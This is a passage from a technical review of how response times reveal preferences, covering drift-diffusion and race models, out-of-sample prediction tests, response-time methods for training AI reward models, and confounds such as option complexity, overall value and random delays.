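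The disagreement may come partly from the methods. The study of valuations has to assume that the noise in them is well behaved, but the preference reversals described earlier suggest that people overprice long shots. The study of choices makes no assumptions about the shape of the noise, but with 11 repetitions per pair, chance could considerably affect its results. It also assumes that a person's chronometric function is the same for the safer and the riskier option, which would be false if people recognize a sure amount faster than they evaluate a gamble.

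## How well do models fitted to response times predict choices?

If response times carry information about preferences, they should help predict choices that were not used in the estimation. Tests usually compare a model that uses response times with one fitted to choices alone. Some use response times from real people, while others use times simulated from a drift-diffusion model. Tests on simulated times can only show how useful response times would be if that model were right.

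### Finding indifference from slow choices

A person's slowest choices should lie near the point of indifference. Suppose someone chooses between $25 today and a larger sum in 30 days. They take 1.1 seconds when the larger sum is $28, 1.9 at $31, 3 at $34, 1.8 at $37 and 1.2 at $40. The times peak at $34, so $34 in 30 days is probably worth about $25 today to them. Under the hyperbolic formula, 34/(1 + 30k) = 25, which gives a discount rate k of 0.012. Without seeing any of their choices, we can then predict that this person would choose $25 today over $40 in 60 days, which is worth only about $23 to them.

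According to Echenique and colleagues, Schotter and Trevino (2021) showed that response times may predict people's later behaviour in strategic situations better than their choices do.

A single slow choice is unreliable evidence about a person's preferences, because the person may just have been distracted. Konovalov and Krajbich instead fitted a drift-diffusion model to all of a person's response times, ignoring the choices. Each candidate value of k implies a drift rate for every question, and therefore a distribution of response times. They looked for the value that made the observed times most likely, allowing for both boundaries because, without the choices, a researcher doesn't know which one the evidence reached.

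They analyzed four datasets:

| What the choices measure | People | Choices per person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, with bets adapted to earlier answers | 61 | 30 | None |
| Loss aversion, with the same bets for everyone | 39 | 276 | None |
| Patience | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds |
| Concern about unequal payoffs | 30 | 120 | 10 seconds |

The agreement between rankings of people based on response times and rankings based on all their choices was statistically significant, though not necessarily close. A researcher can therefore learn something about preferences from response times alone.

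Response times also helped distinguish people who made the same choices. If Anne and Bob both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, we can't tell from their choices who is more patient. But if Anne took five seconds and Bob ten, Anne is probably further from indifference, and so more patient. Everyone in the adaptive experiment faced the same first bet, and Konovalov and Krajbich could rank people by loss aversion better than chance using only the time they spent on it. They could also rank people using only their response times on questions where nearly everyone chose the same option.

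In two of the experiments, people answered the same questions twice. They were more likely to change their answer if they had been slow the first time. A model fitted to choices could not have predicted this from one answer.

### Adding times to choices

Most researchers have data on both choices and response times. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the logistic model, fitted only to choices, with a drift-diffusion model fitted to both.

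With fixed boundaries, the two models give choice probabilities of the same form, so one can predict choices better than the other only if it estimates the utility differences better. Suppose the customer chooses coffee over water ten times out of ten. The logistic model fits these choices best with an infinite difference, since any finite one predicts that the customer will sometimes choose water. If the boundary is 1, the drift-diffusion model gives a difference of about 2 if the orders took half a second on average, and about 4 if they took a quarter of a second.

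Clithero found that the drift-diffusion model improved predictions of food choices. Its predicted choice frequencies were off by 0.209 on average, which is like predicting 70% for an option that people chose 91% of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer later applied their own method, which doesn't assume a particular decision process or shape of noise, to the same data. Their average error was slightly larger, at 0.237.

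*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* describes a similar comparison in a series of consumer choice experiments. The drift-diffusion model forecast choices better than multinomial logit, a standard model in marketing. Its advantage was larger when forecasting the choices of new consumers than when forecasting further choices by the same consumers.

### Predicting choices between gambles

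The method of comparing two options through a third option, explained in the section on inverting the function, makes predictions without a formula for utility. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested it on two existing datasets in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries.

In the first, from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. The lotteries came in two sets of five, with one lottery in both sets. The researchers used this shared lottery as the reference and ranked the others from the eight pairs that included it. They then predicted choices in the other twelve pairs.

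In the second, from Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people lay in a brain scanner and chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs of five lotteries. The researchers took each lottery in turn as the reference, used the four pairs that included it to predict the other six, and averaged the results over the five references.

They compared the method with four standard models fitted to the same pairs. Two of these models put the noise in the utilities, and two in the person's attitude to risk. Each model used one of two common formulas for the utility of money. Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying all the sums by the same factor doesn't change a person's preferences. Under constant absolute risk aversion, adding the same amount to all the sums doesn't change them.

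| Method | Correct choices, first dataset | Correct choices, second dataset | Error in frequencies, first dataset | Error in frequencies, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response times and a reference lottery | 76% | 72% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Noise in utility, constant relative | 58% | 51% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Noise in utility, constant absolute | 60% | 56% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Noise in risk attitude, constant relative | 55% | 59% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
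| Noise in risk attitude, constant absolute | 57% | 55% | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The new method predicted people's choices much better than any of the standard models did, but its accuracy for individual people ranged from 50% to 100% in the first dataset and from 33% to 100% in the second.

The method based on response times had no consistent advantage in predicting how often people would choose each option. One standard model did better in the first dataset and two others did better in the second, though not significantly after correction for multiple tests. Predicting frequencies requires the extra assumption that noise has the same distribution for every pair of options. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that this assumption may be wrong for these choices.

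It is hard to tell how much of the success in predicting choices is due to response times. The standard models ignore response times, but they also assume that each person's preferences fit a formula with a single attitude to risk. If the formula is wrong, any method that ranks the lotteries without it might predict choices better, even without using response times. A better test would compare the response-time method with one that ranks the lotteries from choice frequencies alone, also without assuming a formula.

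Some of the predictions don't use response times, because choices alone rank two lotteries when the reference falls between them. With five lotteries and a consistent ranking, choices determine four of the six predictions when the reference is the middle lottery, but none when it is the best or worst. Averaged over the five possible references, they determine a third of the predictions.

Using the same method, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer had earlier correctly predicted 81% of choices between snacks, but their test did not include the standard models for gambles.

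### The ratio of choice to time

Echenique and colleagues' estimator is the average choice, coded as 1 or −1, divided by the average time. In a drift-diffusion model with fixed boundaries, this ratio is the drift divided by B.

To predict new choices, we need to connect the ratio to the features of the options. Suppose the drift is a times the extra dollars from waiting, minus c times the days of delay, and B is 1. A person chooses many times from two pairs:

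- Waiting 30 days for $4 more has a ratio of 1, so 4a − 30c = 1.
- Waiting 60 days for $2 more has a ratio of −1, so 2a − 60c = −1.

The solution is a = 0.5 and c = 1/30. For a new pair in which the later option pays $5 more after 90 days, the predicted drift is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so we expect the person to take the money now about 73% of the time.

In most experiments people see each pair only once or twice, so we can't calculate a reliable ratio for each one. The loss function given earlier, tg²/2 − sg, solves this problem by pooling the choices, where t is the time, s is the score and g is the ratio predicted from a and c. On average, the loss exceeds its minimum by half the mean time multiplied by the squared error in g. The average loss is therefore smallest when every predicted ratio is correct, and errors count for more on pairs that take longer.

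If the drift-diffusion model is right, minimizing this loss gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood. The loss also works in some cases where maximum likelihood is impractical. For example, the evidence might start from a random point instead of zero, which can make wrong choices faster than right ones. The likelihood then depends on the unknown distribution of starting points. But if the starting points average zero, the average movement of the evidence is still B times the average score. This movement also equals the drift times the mean time, so the ratio of the average score to the mean time is still the drift divided by B.

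#### The test on delayed payments

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. Each of 100 people made about 141 choices between a smaller amount immediately and $10 later. The researchers fitted separate models to each person's first 100 choices and used them to predict the remaining 40 or so.

| Model | Wrong predictions | Out of 40 choices |
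|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, fitted to choices and times | 6.3% | 2.5 |
| Drift-diffusion, fitted to choices only | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Race model, fitted to choices and times | 12.2% | 4.9 |

Using response times removed about a sixth of the prediction errors, or roughly half a wrong prediction per person. The choice of model mattered more. The race model predicted choices less accurately than the drift-diffusion model, even when only the race model used response times. That comparison covers just one race model, with two of its parameters fixed in advance.

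Including response times also made almost 90% of people appear more patient than they did from their choices alone. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model with response times made better predictions.

The fitted models also predicted response times. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. In a drift-diffusion model, only about 80% should fall within that interval when the drift is small or moderate, so the fitted models seem to have overestimated how much people's response times vary.

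### When do times add most?

We can learn little from choices about the size of a utility difference when people nearly always choose the same option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip most of the products they see. The shop can't tell from the skips alone which products a customer almost bought, but a slow skip suggests that the product was more tempting than one the customer skipped immediately.

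We can calculate how much information response times add if the drift-diffusion model is right and we know its boundary. Information here measures how precisely the data let us estimate a parameter, so doubling the information per choice halves the number of choices needed for the same precision. When the boundary B and the noise σ both equal 1, a choice without its time carries information 1 − tanh²(μ) about the drift μ. A choice with its time carries tanh(μ)/μ, which is also the mean decision time.

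| Drift μ | Probability of the better option | Information from the choice | Information from the choice and time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equal options) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.25 | 186 |

When the two options are equal, response times add nothing to what the choices reveal about the difference in utility. The curve of mean time against drift is flat at that point, so a slightly larger difference would barely change the times. When the drift is 4, people almost always choose the same option, but a slightly larger difference would still make them choose faster.

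For some purposes, the benefit is smaller than the last column shows. Whether the difference in utility is 2 or 4 hardly affects the prediction that the customer will choose coffee over water, but it matters more for predicting other choices, such as whether the customer would still choose coffee if it became much more expensive.

The benefit also shrinks as choices accumulate. Echenique and colleagues used 100 choices per person, over both easy and hard questions, to estimate how that person weighed money against delay. Those choices alone predicted more than 92% of new choices, which left little room for improvement. Konovalov and Krajbich's ranking of people from a single bet is closer to the opposite extreme, where the choice gives almost no information about how strong the preference is.

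Instead of recording times, a researcher could ask only about close pairs, where choices are more informative. But those choices take longer, and finding the pairs requires knowing roughly what the person likes. In the drift-diffusion model, the information in a timed choice equals its mean decision time, so the information per second of deliberation is the same at every drift. Without the time, a choice carries less information per second as the drift grows.

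Li and colleagues compared these strategies in simulations. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then used the fitted models as artificial participants. A program had a fixed amount of time to find each artificial participant's favourite option by asking questions. It made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. When it used choices alone, it was less accurate if it concentrated on close pairs than if it spread its questions more evenly. The program did about as well when it wasn't given the portion of each response time spent seeing the options and pressing a button.

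The drift-diffusion model generated all of the choices and times in these simulations. The original data made the parameters realistic, but the simulations could not test whether real people depart from the model in ways that would cause the program to make errors.

### Training AI reward models

Developers of AI systems often show people two outputs, such as two answers to a question, and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as logit. The score corresponds to utility, so response times might help show how much better one output is than another.

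#### Simulated times

In this setting, people rarely see the same pair twice. One approach is to train a second model to predict how long each choice should take, but that model's errors can distort the reward model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes a loss function that largely removes this distortion.

Suppose the true difference between two images is 1 and the boundary is 1, so the average score and the mean time are both 0.76. If the second model predicts 0.84 seconds, dividing the score by the predicted time gives 0.91 instead of 1. The new loss function also uses a rough first estimate of the difference, perhaps from choices alone. If that estimate is 0.9, the corrected value is

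(0.76 + 0.9 × (0.84 − 0.76)) / 0.84 = 0.99

The predicted time and the first estimate are each off by about 10%, but the result is off by only about 1%, because the error that remains is roughly the product of the two. (The loss used by Echenique and colleagues needs no predicted times, since it works directly with the observed ones.)

Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the difference in score, while the variance of estimates that also use response times grows much more slowly. They tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text. They simulated the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model in place of human taste. Their method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone, and its estimates led to better selections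 of images.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. Its method sorts each person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger differences in score to faster choices. It never compares one person's times with another's, so it doesn't matter if some people are generally slow. The exact relationship between time and the difference in utility doesn't matter either, as long as times get shorter as the difference grows.

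On artificial data in which some groups were slower to choose than others, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a model trained on choices alone while using 61% to 83% of the data. The exact share depended on how the choices and times were generated. A rival method, which assumed a specific formula for the times and ignored the differences in speed, did worse than the model trained on choices alone.

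#### Human times

The evidence from real people is more mixed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find which output has the higher average utility when a dataset combines choices from many anonymous people with different tastes.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 0.5 in utility and 30% prefer answer B by 2. B has the higher average utility, by 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. But in a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, people choose A about 52% of the time, so a reward model trained on the choices would favour A. Scoring each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B, then dividing the average score by the average response time, would still favour A, because response times are always positive.

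The 2026 paper instead gives each choice a weight that depends on how long the choice took. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after a quarter of a second has a weight of 3. The weight falls to 1 after half a second, 0.16 after one second and almost zero after two. If we count choices of A as positive and choices of B as negative, the average weighted choice approaches the correct value, −0.25, as more people answer. Each person needs to answer only once.

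This method is very sensitive to accidental clicks, because a choice made after a hundredth of a second would have a weight of about 99. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which it estimates mainly from the fastest times.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues tested the method on human response times from the same experiment with delayed payments, using 13,793 choices by 98 people. They first used each person's choices to estimate how that person weighed money against delay, and averaged the estimates. They then tried to recover this average from up to 5,000 choices without knowing who had made them.

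The researchers could compare only the relative weights on money and delay, which they represented as the direction of an arrow. At the largest sample size, the estimate from choices and response times was less than four degrees from the target. The estimate from choices alone was also fairly accurate, levelling off at six to seven degrees from the target. The test involved only two features, far fewer than affect people's judgments of an AI system's answers.

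Kaufmann and colleagues applied ResponseRank to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four people judging each pair. They then evaluated the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

The annotators' response times were not a useful signal. When the researchers instead ranked the pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed, the score on RewardBench 2 rose by 3 percentage points compared with training on choices alone. The method can therefore benefit from information about the strength of preferences, but the recorded times seem to have contained little of it. This may be because they also included the time annotators spent rating how strong their preference was, judging the answers on several qualities and explaining their decisions.

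## When does a slow choice not mean a small utility difference?

A person with a clear preference may still choose slowly because the options are hard to read or compare. Someone who is almost indifferent may choose quickly because thinking longer doesn't seem worth the effort. An observer who converts response times into utility differences will be wrong in both cases.

### Reading time and slow people

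Most models of evidence accumulation separate the time spent deciding from the time spent taking in the options and making the movement, according to *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions*. Subtracting the time spent on taking in the options and moving, as described earlier, works if it is the same for every choice. But two insurance policies may take a minute to read and two photographs of snacks half a second to see, so the policies will seem closer in utility however much the person prefers one to the other. Measuring the time only after people have read the options helps, but they may begin to decide while they are still reading.

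Measured response time also depends on when the clock stops. In their happiness survey, Liu and Netzer measured response time up to the last click before a person submitted the answer, which leaves out any pause before submission. Benkert and colleagues couldn't do this with the vaccination data, because people could submit the preset answer without clicking on anything first.

Some people are slow at everything. The usual remedy, described earlier, is to divide each response time by the same person's time on a baseline question. In the model by Benkert and colleagues, this works even if slow people also tend to have stronger preferences.

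But normalization can introduce new errors. If the baseline question is about marital status, someone who separated last month may need ten seconds to answer it. Their other answers will then look fast by comparison, making them seem more decisive than they are. In two of their applications, Benkert and colleagues used the time spent on the rest of the study as the baseline, because it depends less on any single question. They also warn that no baseline helps if one group finds the main question more confusing but answers the baseline question just as fast.

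People may not have a single speed that applies to both easy and hard questions. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that more intelligent people were faster on simple tests but took longer on hard ones. Suppose one person takes one second to answer the baseline question and 12 seconds to make a hard choice, while another takes two seconds and eight seconds. The first person takes 1.5 times as long as the second over the hard choice, but three times as long once each person's time is divided by their baseline.

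Kaufmann and colleagues' ranking method avoids this problem because it never compares one person's times with another's. They suggest that researchers can also group choices by session or text complexity. Smaller groups leave fewer comparisons, however, and researchers can't use response times to tell whether Anne is more patient than Bob if they never compare her times with his.

### When one option is faster to choose

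Theorem 1 tests whether one option is ahead at every time. As explained earlier, an analyst has to adjust this test if one option is faster to choose at the same utility difference. Benkert and colleagues write the adjustment as a function m. If choosing coffee takes t seconds at some utility difference, choosing tea at the same difference takes m(t) seconds. The data then reveal a preference for coffee if

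p(tea) · F_tea(m(t)) ≤ p(coffee) · F_coffee(t) for every t

where p is the probability of choosing a drink and F the share of its orders made by a given time. If tea is slower to choose, m(t) is greater than t and the test becomes harder for coffee to pass. If tea is faster, the test becomes easier.

In the earlier example with logit noise, an underlying difference of 0.5 and r(v) = 1/v, the customer orders coffee within 0.25 seconds on 2.9% of mornings. An analyst who suspects that tea takes 10% longer should compare this with tea orders made within 0.275 seconds, which happen on 1.6% of mornings. Coffee is still ahead, and it falls behind only at cutoffs so short that orders that fast occur about once in 36,000 mornings. If the analyst suspects that tea takes 50% longer, the comparison is with tea orders made within 0.375 seconds, which happen on 4.0% of mornings, so the analyst can no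 longer infer a preference from the data.

The adjustment requires information from outside the data, because some model with equal speeds will fit any data on a single pair. If the speeds differ because of the buttons, an experimenter can measure that difference separately or assign the options to buttons at random. Neither method works if one option is itself quicker to evaluate.

### Intuition or strength of preference?

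Some researchers think that people take longer to choose some options than others because they choose them in different ways. In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein (2007) timed several thousand answers that students and lecture audiences gave to hypothetical decisions and games. Response times differed significantly between answers, and Rubinstein suggested that instinctive choices take less time than those that require reasoning.

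In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Response time and decision making*, Rubinstein's 2013 follow-up, says the earlier work treated offering half as the instinctive choice. This fits dual-process theories, which *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes as distinguishing processes that a stimulus triggers automatically from deliberate ones that use working memory.

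A chronometric function can produce the same pattern without two processes. If most questions in an experiment make the selfish option much more attractive, people will usually choose it, and quickly. Those who choose the generous option will often be close to indifferent, and therefore slow. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) tested this explanation in three experiments in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*.

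In the first study, 25 people made 70 choices between dividing money selfishly and dividing it more generously. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a significant difference. But people chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the more often someone did so, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones. After the researchers controlled for the difference in utility, the type of choice had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.38).

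The second experiment offered 41 people $25 immediately or a larger sum later. The full set of questions was balanced, and people were about equally fast whichever option they chose. When the researchers kept only 140 of the 216 questions, selected to favour the immediate payment, choices of that payment became significantly faster. An experimenter who happened to ask only those questions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

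The third experiment is the most convincing because it directly changed how attractive it was to be generous. In groups of four, 175 people each decided how much of 40 units of money to put into a common pool. In an influential earlier study, Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that people who decided faster contributed more, and they took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues repeated the game from that study with three different rates of return on contributions.

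| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the earlier study) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

People who decided faster contributed less when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap, though the difference in the middle row was not significant. If cooperation were simply the faster response, they should have contributed more in all three versions.

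These results don't rule out intuition. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated utilities from the same choices they timed, so the circularity problem described earlier applies. A sample of 25 people could also be too small to detect a modest difference in speed. Krajbich and colleagues say that people may still have a bias towards generosity, and that their results don't address experiments that put people under time pressure. The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* advises against firm conclusions about social preferences and response times. It adds that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough to be deliberate.

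### Two good options

People choose unusually fast between two very good options. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) reanalyzed 40 datasets and measured the effect of overall value, the sum of the two options' values, while controlling for the difference between them. In choices based on preference, such as those between snacks, response times fell by about 4.5% for each standard deviation increase in overall value. Overall value had almost no effect when people compared numbers or gambles.

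People choose about 9% faster from a pair whose overall value is one standard deviation above the average than from a pair one standard deviation below it. With r(v) = 1/v, an observer who ignored this would infer a utility difference about 10% larger for the better pair. This error is modest, but the effect varied a lot between datasets. In one of the 21 datasets on preferences, people were significantly slower when overall value was high.

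Perhaps people are better at telling good options apart, so that a gap of one point on a rating scale means more at the top than at the bottom. Shevlin and co-authors argued for this greater sensitivity in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (2022). They found that people were both faster and more accurate when the options were valuable. Across the 40 datasets, however, Pirrone and colleagues found no consistent effect on accuracy, except that people were less accurate when comparing brighter stimuli. They also found that people chose faster between two equally valued options when both were good, which greater sensitivity can't explain if the values really are equal.

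Other researchers suspect that valuable options may make people try harder, an objection that Shevlin, Smith and colleagues discuss in *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022). Expectations also affect how quickly people choose. People slowed down when researchers told them in advance that a valuable choice was coming, according to Ohio State University's *People are fast and accurate when making high-value decisions* (2022). A later talk by Shevlin, Smith and Hausfeld, *Explicit value cues and response caution in value-based decisions*, reports that the effect of overall value reversed for people who had this information.

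A researcher can control for overall value, but this requires estimates of the utilities that the response times were supposed to reveal. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* describes an experiment that changed the magnitude of the utilities without changing their difference or needing to estimate them. This method shows whether magnitude affects response times in a given experiment, but it doesn't correct times already collected.

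When ranking two options by how quickly a person chooses between each and a third, reference option, it is also safer to use a reference that is worse than both. If coffee is better than tea and both are better than the reference, coffee's pair has the larger utility difference and the higher overall value. Both speed up the choice, so the ranking is right. If the reference is better than both, coffee's pair still has the higher overall value, which speeds up the choice, but it has the smaller utility difference, which slows it, so the ranking can be wrong. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it uses a single pair, whose overall value is the same whichever option the person chooses.

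### Complexity and dominance

In an example by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1972), which Benkert and colleagues discuss, a person chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. The choice requires no thought, although a dollar hardly changes the value of the trip. The same person might take a long time to choose between Paris and Rome. An observer who applied one chronometric function to both pairs would conclude that the extra dollar makes a larger difference to utility than the choice of city.

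Because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let the noise differ between pairs, their model can explain why people always take the dollar, but not why they take it so quickly. Suppose the dollar is worth 0.01 in utility. If people always take it, the realised utility difference v is never negative, and it averages 0.01. So v can be 1 or more in at most 1% of choices, since otherwise its average would be above 0.01. If the response time in seconds is r(v) = 1/v, a choice takes a second or less only when v is at least 1, so at most 1% of choices could be that fast.

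The chronometric function has to differ between pairs to fit the quick choices as well. Theorem 1 still applies, because it only needs the function to be the same for both options within a pair. But ranking two options by comparing each with a third can fail. For example, if someone chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris in one second, and Rome over Paris in ten, the method ranks Paris plus a dollar above Rome.

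Researchers can leave out pairs in which one option is plainly better, but many other pairs differ in complexity in less obvious ways. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention a model by He and Natenzon that divides each utility difference by a measure of how hard the two options are to compare. A trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar would be very easy to compare, so even a tiny utility difference could produce consistent choices. To apply this idea to response times, researchers would have to measure the difficulty of comparison without using the response times themselves.

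### Difficulty known in advance

In the examples so far, greater complexity makes people slower. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that it can also make them faster. In its model, one of two options is better, and the person can gather noisy evidence about which one it is, at a fixed cost per second. Greater complexity means a lower signal-to-noise ratio in the evidence. If the person sees the complexity in advance, they can decide how much evidence is worth collecting.

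Suppose the better option is worth 1 more than the other, each second costs 0.1, and both options are equally likely to be the better one. Let k be the signal-to-noise ratio. The person should stop when the log-odds of one option being better reach the value L that solves

L + sinh(L) = k²/0.1

where sinh(L) = (e^L − e^(−L))/2. The mean time is L · tanh(L/2)/(2k²).

| Signal-to-noise ratio k | Probability of choosing correctly | Mean time (seconds) |
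|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.12 |

A choice that takes about half a second could be almost certainly right or little better than a guess. When the evidence is very poor, thinking longer isn't worthwhile, so the person stops deliberating early.

Gonçalves (2026), in a revision of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, emphasizes that this happens only if people see the complexity in advance and adjust to it. If they always stop at the same amount of evidence, more complex problems always take longer. Mixing easy and hard questions in random order makes it harder for people to adjust, although they may still recognize a hard question on sight.

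The model also explains why more able people can be slower. If thinking is easier for them, they finish simple problems sooner but keep working on complex ones that others abandon. Gonçalves gives the example of exams, where students who hand in their work early tend to do either much better or much worse than the rest.

Gonçalves proposes measuring complexity with a small payment instead. Suppose 1 in the example is a dollar, and the experimenter adds one cent to one option's payoff. With k = 0.3, people choose that option about 2 percentage points more often. With k = 2, the increase is less than 0.02 points, because people are nearly certain which option is better when they stop. The payment therefore distinguishes two problems that have almost the same response time. However, an experimenter needs about 8,500 choices with the payment and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting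 a 2-point difference. A cent also has more influence when less is at stake, so the method can't distinguish complexity from a small utility difference unless the stakes are known.

Echenique and Saito consider the opposite theory, in which response time rises with the utility difference because people who know only how much is at stake decide quickly when the stakes are low. This theory fits a quiz question with a known prize better than a choice between drinks. If it held, an observer who wrongly assumed that response time falls with the utility difference would rank two options backwards when inferring their order from response times in choices against a third.

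We can combine the two ideas by setting both the drift and the value of choosing correctly equal to the utility difference in Gonçalves's model. With the same cost of time, the mean time rises from 0.05 seconds at a difference of 0.3 to 1.17 at 1, then falls to 0.62 at 2. A researcher can detect this with three options if the differences fall on both sides of the peak. Suppose the best option's utility exceeds the middle one's by 0.3, and the middle one's exceeds the worst's by 1.2. The mean times for these two choices are 0.05 and 1.08 seconds, and choosing the best over the worst takes 0.88. The largest difference therefore has neither the shortest nor the longest time, so no function that only falls or only rises can fit these times.

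### Random delays

The better option still passes the test in Theorem 1 when people sneeze, look away or hesitate over the button, as long as these delays are independent of the utilities and the noise in utility is symmetric and unbounded. Suppose the delays multiply each response time by a random factor. For any given factor, comparing coffee and tea orders at time t is the same as comparing the original orders at some other time. Coffee was ahead at every time before the delays were added, so it is still ahead after averaging over the possible factors.

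But passing the test is weaker evidence of a preference when the recorded times are noisy. The person in the earlier example took a sure dollar over a lottery 60% of the time, although the lottery had the higher average utility. The lottery was ahead among the fastest choices, so neither option passed. If the recorded times were pure noise, the sure dollar would be ahead by 60 to 40 at every response time, and we would wrongly conclude from the test that the person preferred it.

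Benkert and colleagues therefore use noisy response times to reject properties, such as one group being happier than another at every level. If that property holds, the corresponding condition must also hold in the noisy data, provided the noise has the same distribution in both groups. A clear violation of this condition is evidence against the property, but data that satisfy it don't establish the property. This test doesn't work for some properties, because noise can produce a violation even when the property holds. For example, two distribution functions that cross only once may cross several times after the noise is added.

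Rankings based on critical times are more fragile because they depend on exact percentiles. Suppose juice is better than cocoa by 0.6 and tea is better than cocoa by 0.5, with r(v) = 1/v. The noise in utility is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for juice against cocoa and 0.25 for tea against cocoa. Suppose also that random variation makes half of all times 50% longer and the other half 50% shorter.

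| Choice | Critical time without noise in times | Critical time with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Juice over cocoa | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Tea over cocoa | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The method correctly ranks juice above tea when the times contain no noise, but adding noise to them reverses the ranking. Tea's critical time is at the 2nd percentile, where a few shortened times make a large difference, while juice's is near the 73rd. If the noise in utility had the same distribution for both pairs, the ranking would still be correct, but choice frequencies alone would then be enough to find it.

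Predictions of choice frequencies may be only slightly off. In the earlier probit example, the correct probability of choosing coffee over tea was 69.1%. The formula in Theorem 3 gives 68.6% with the same noise in the times, and would give 61% if the times were pure noise.

Inverting individual times no longer recovers the distribution of v. With r(v) = 1/v and the same noise, the average of the inverted times overstates every underlying difference by a third but preserves their ratios. For other functions, even the ratios can be wrong.

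All these results require the delays to be independent of the utilities, which may not be true of the eBay sellers mentioned earlier.
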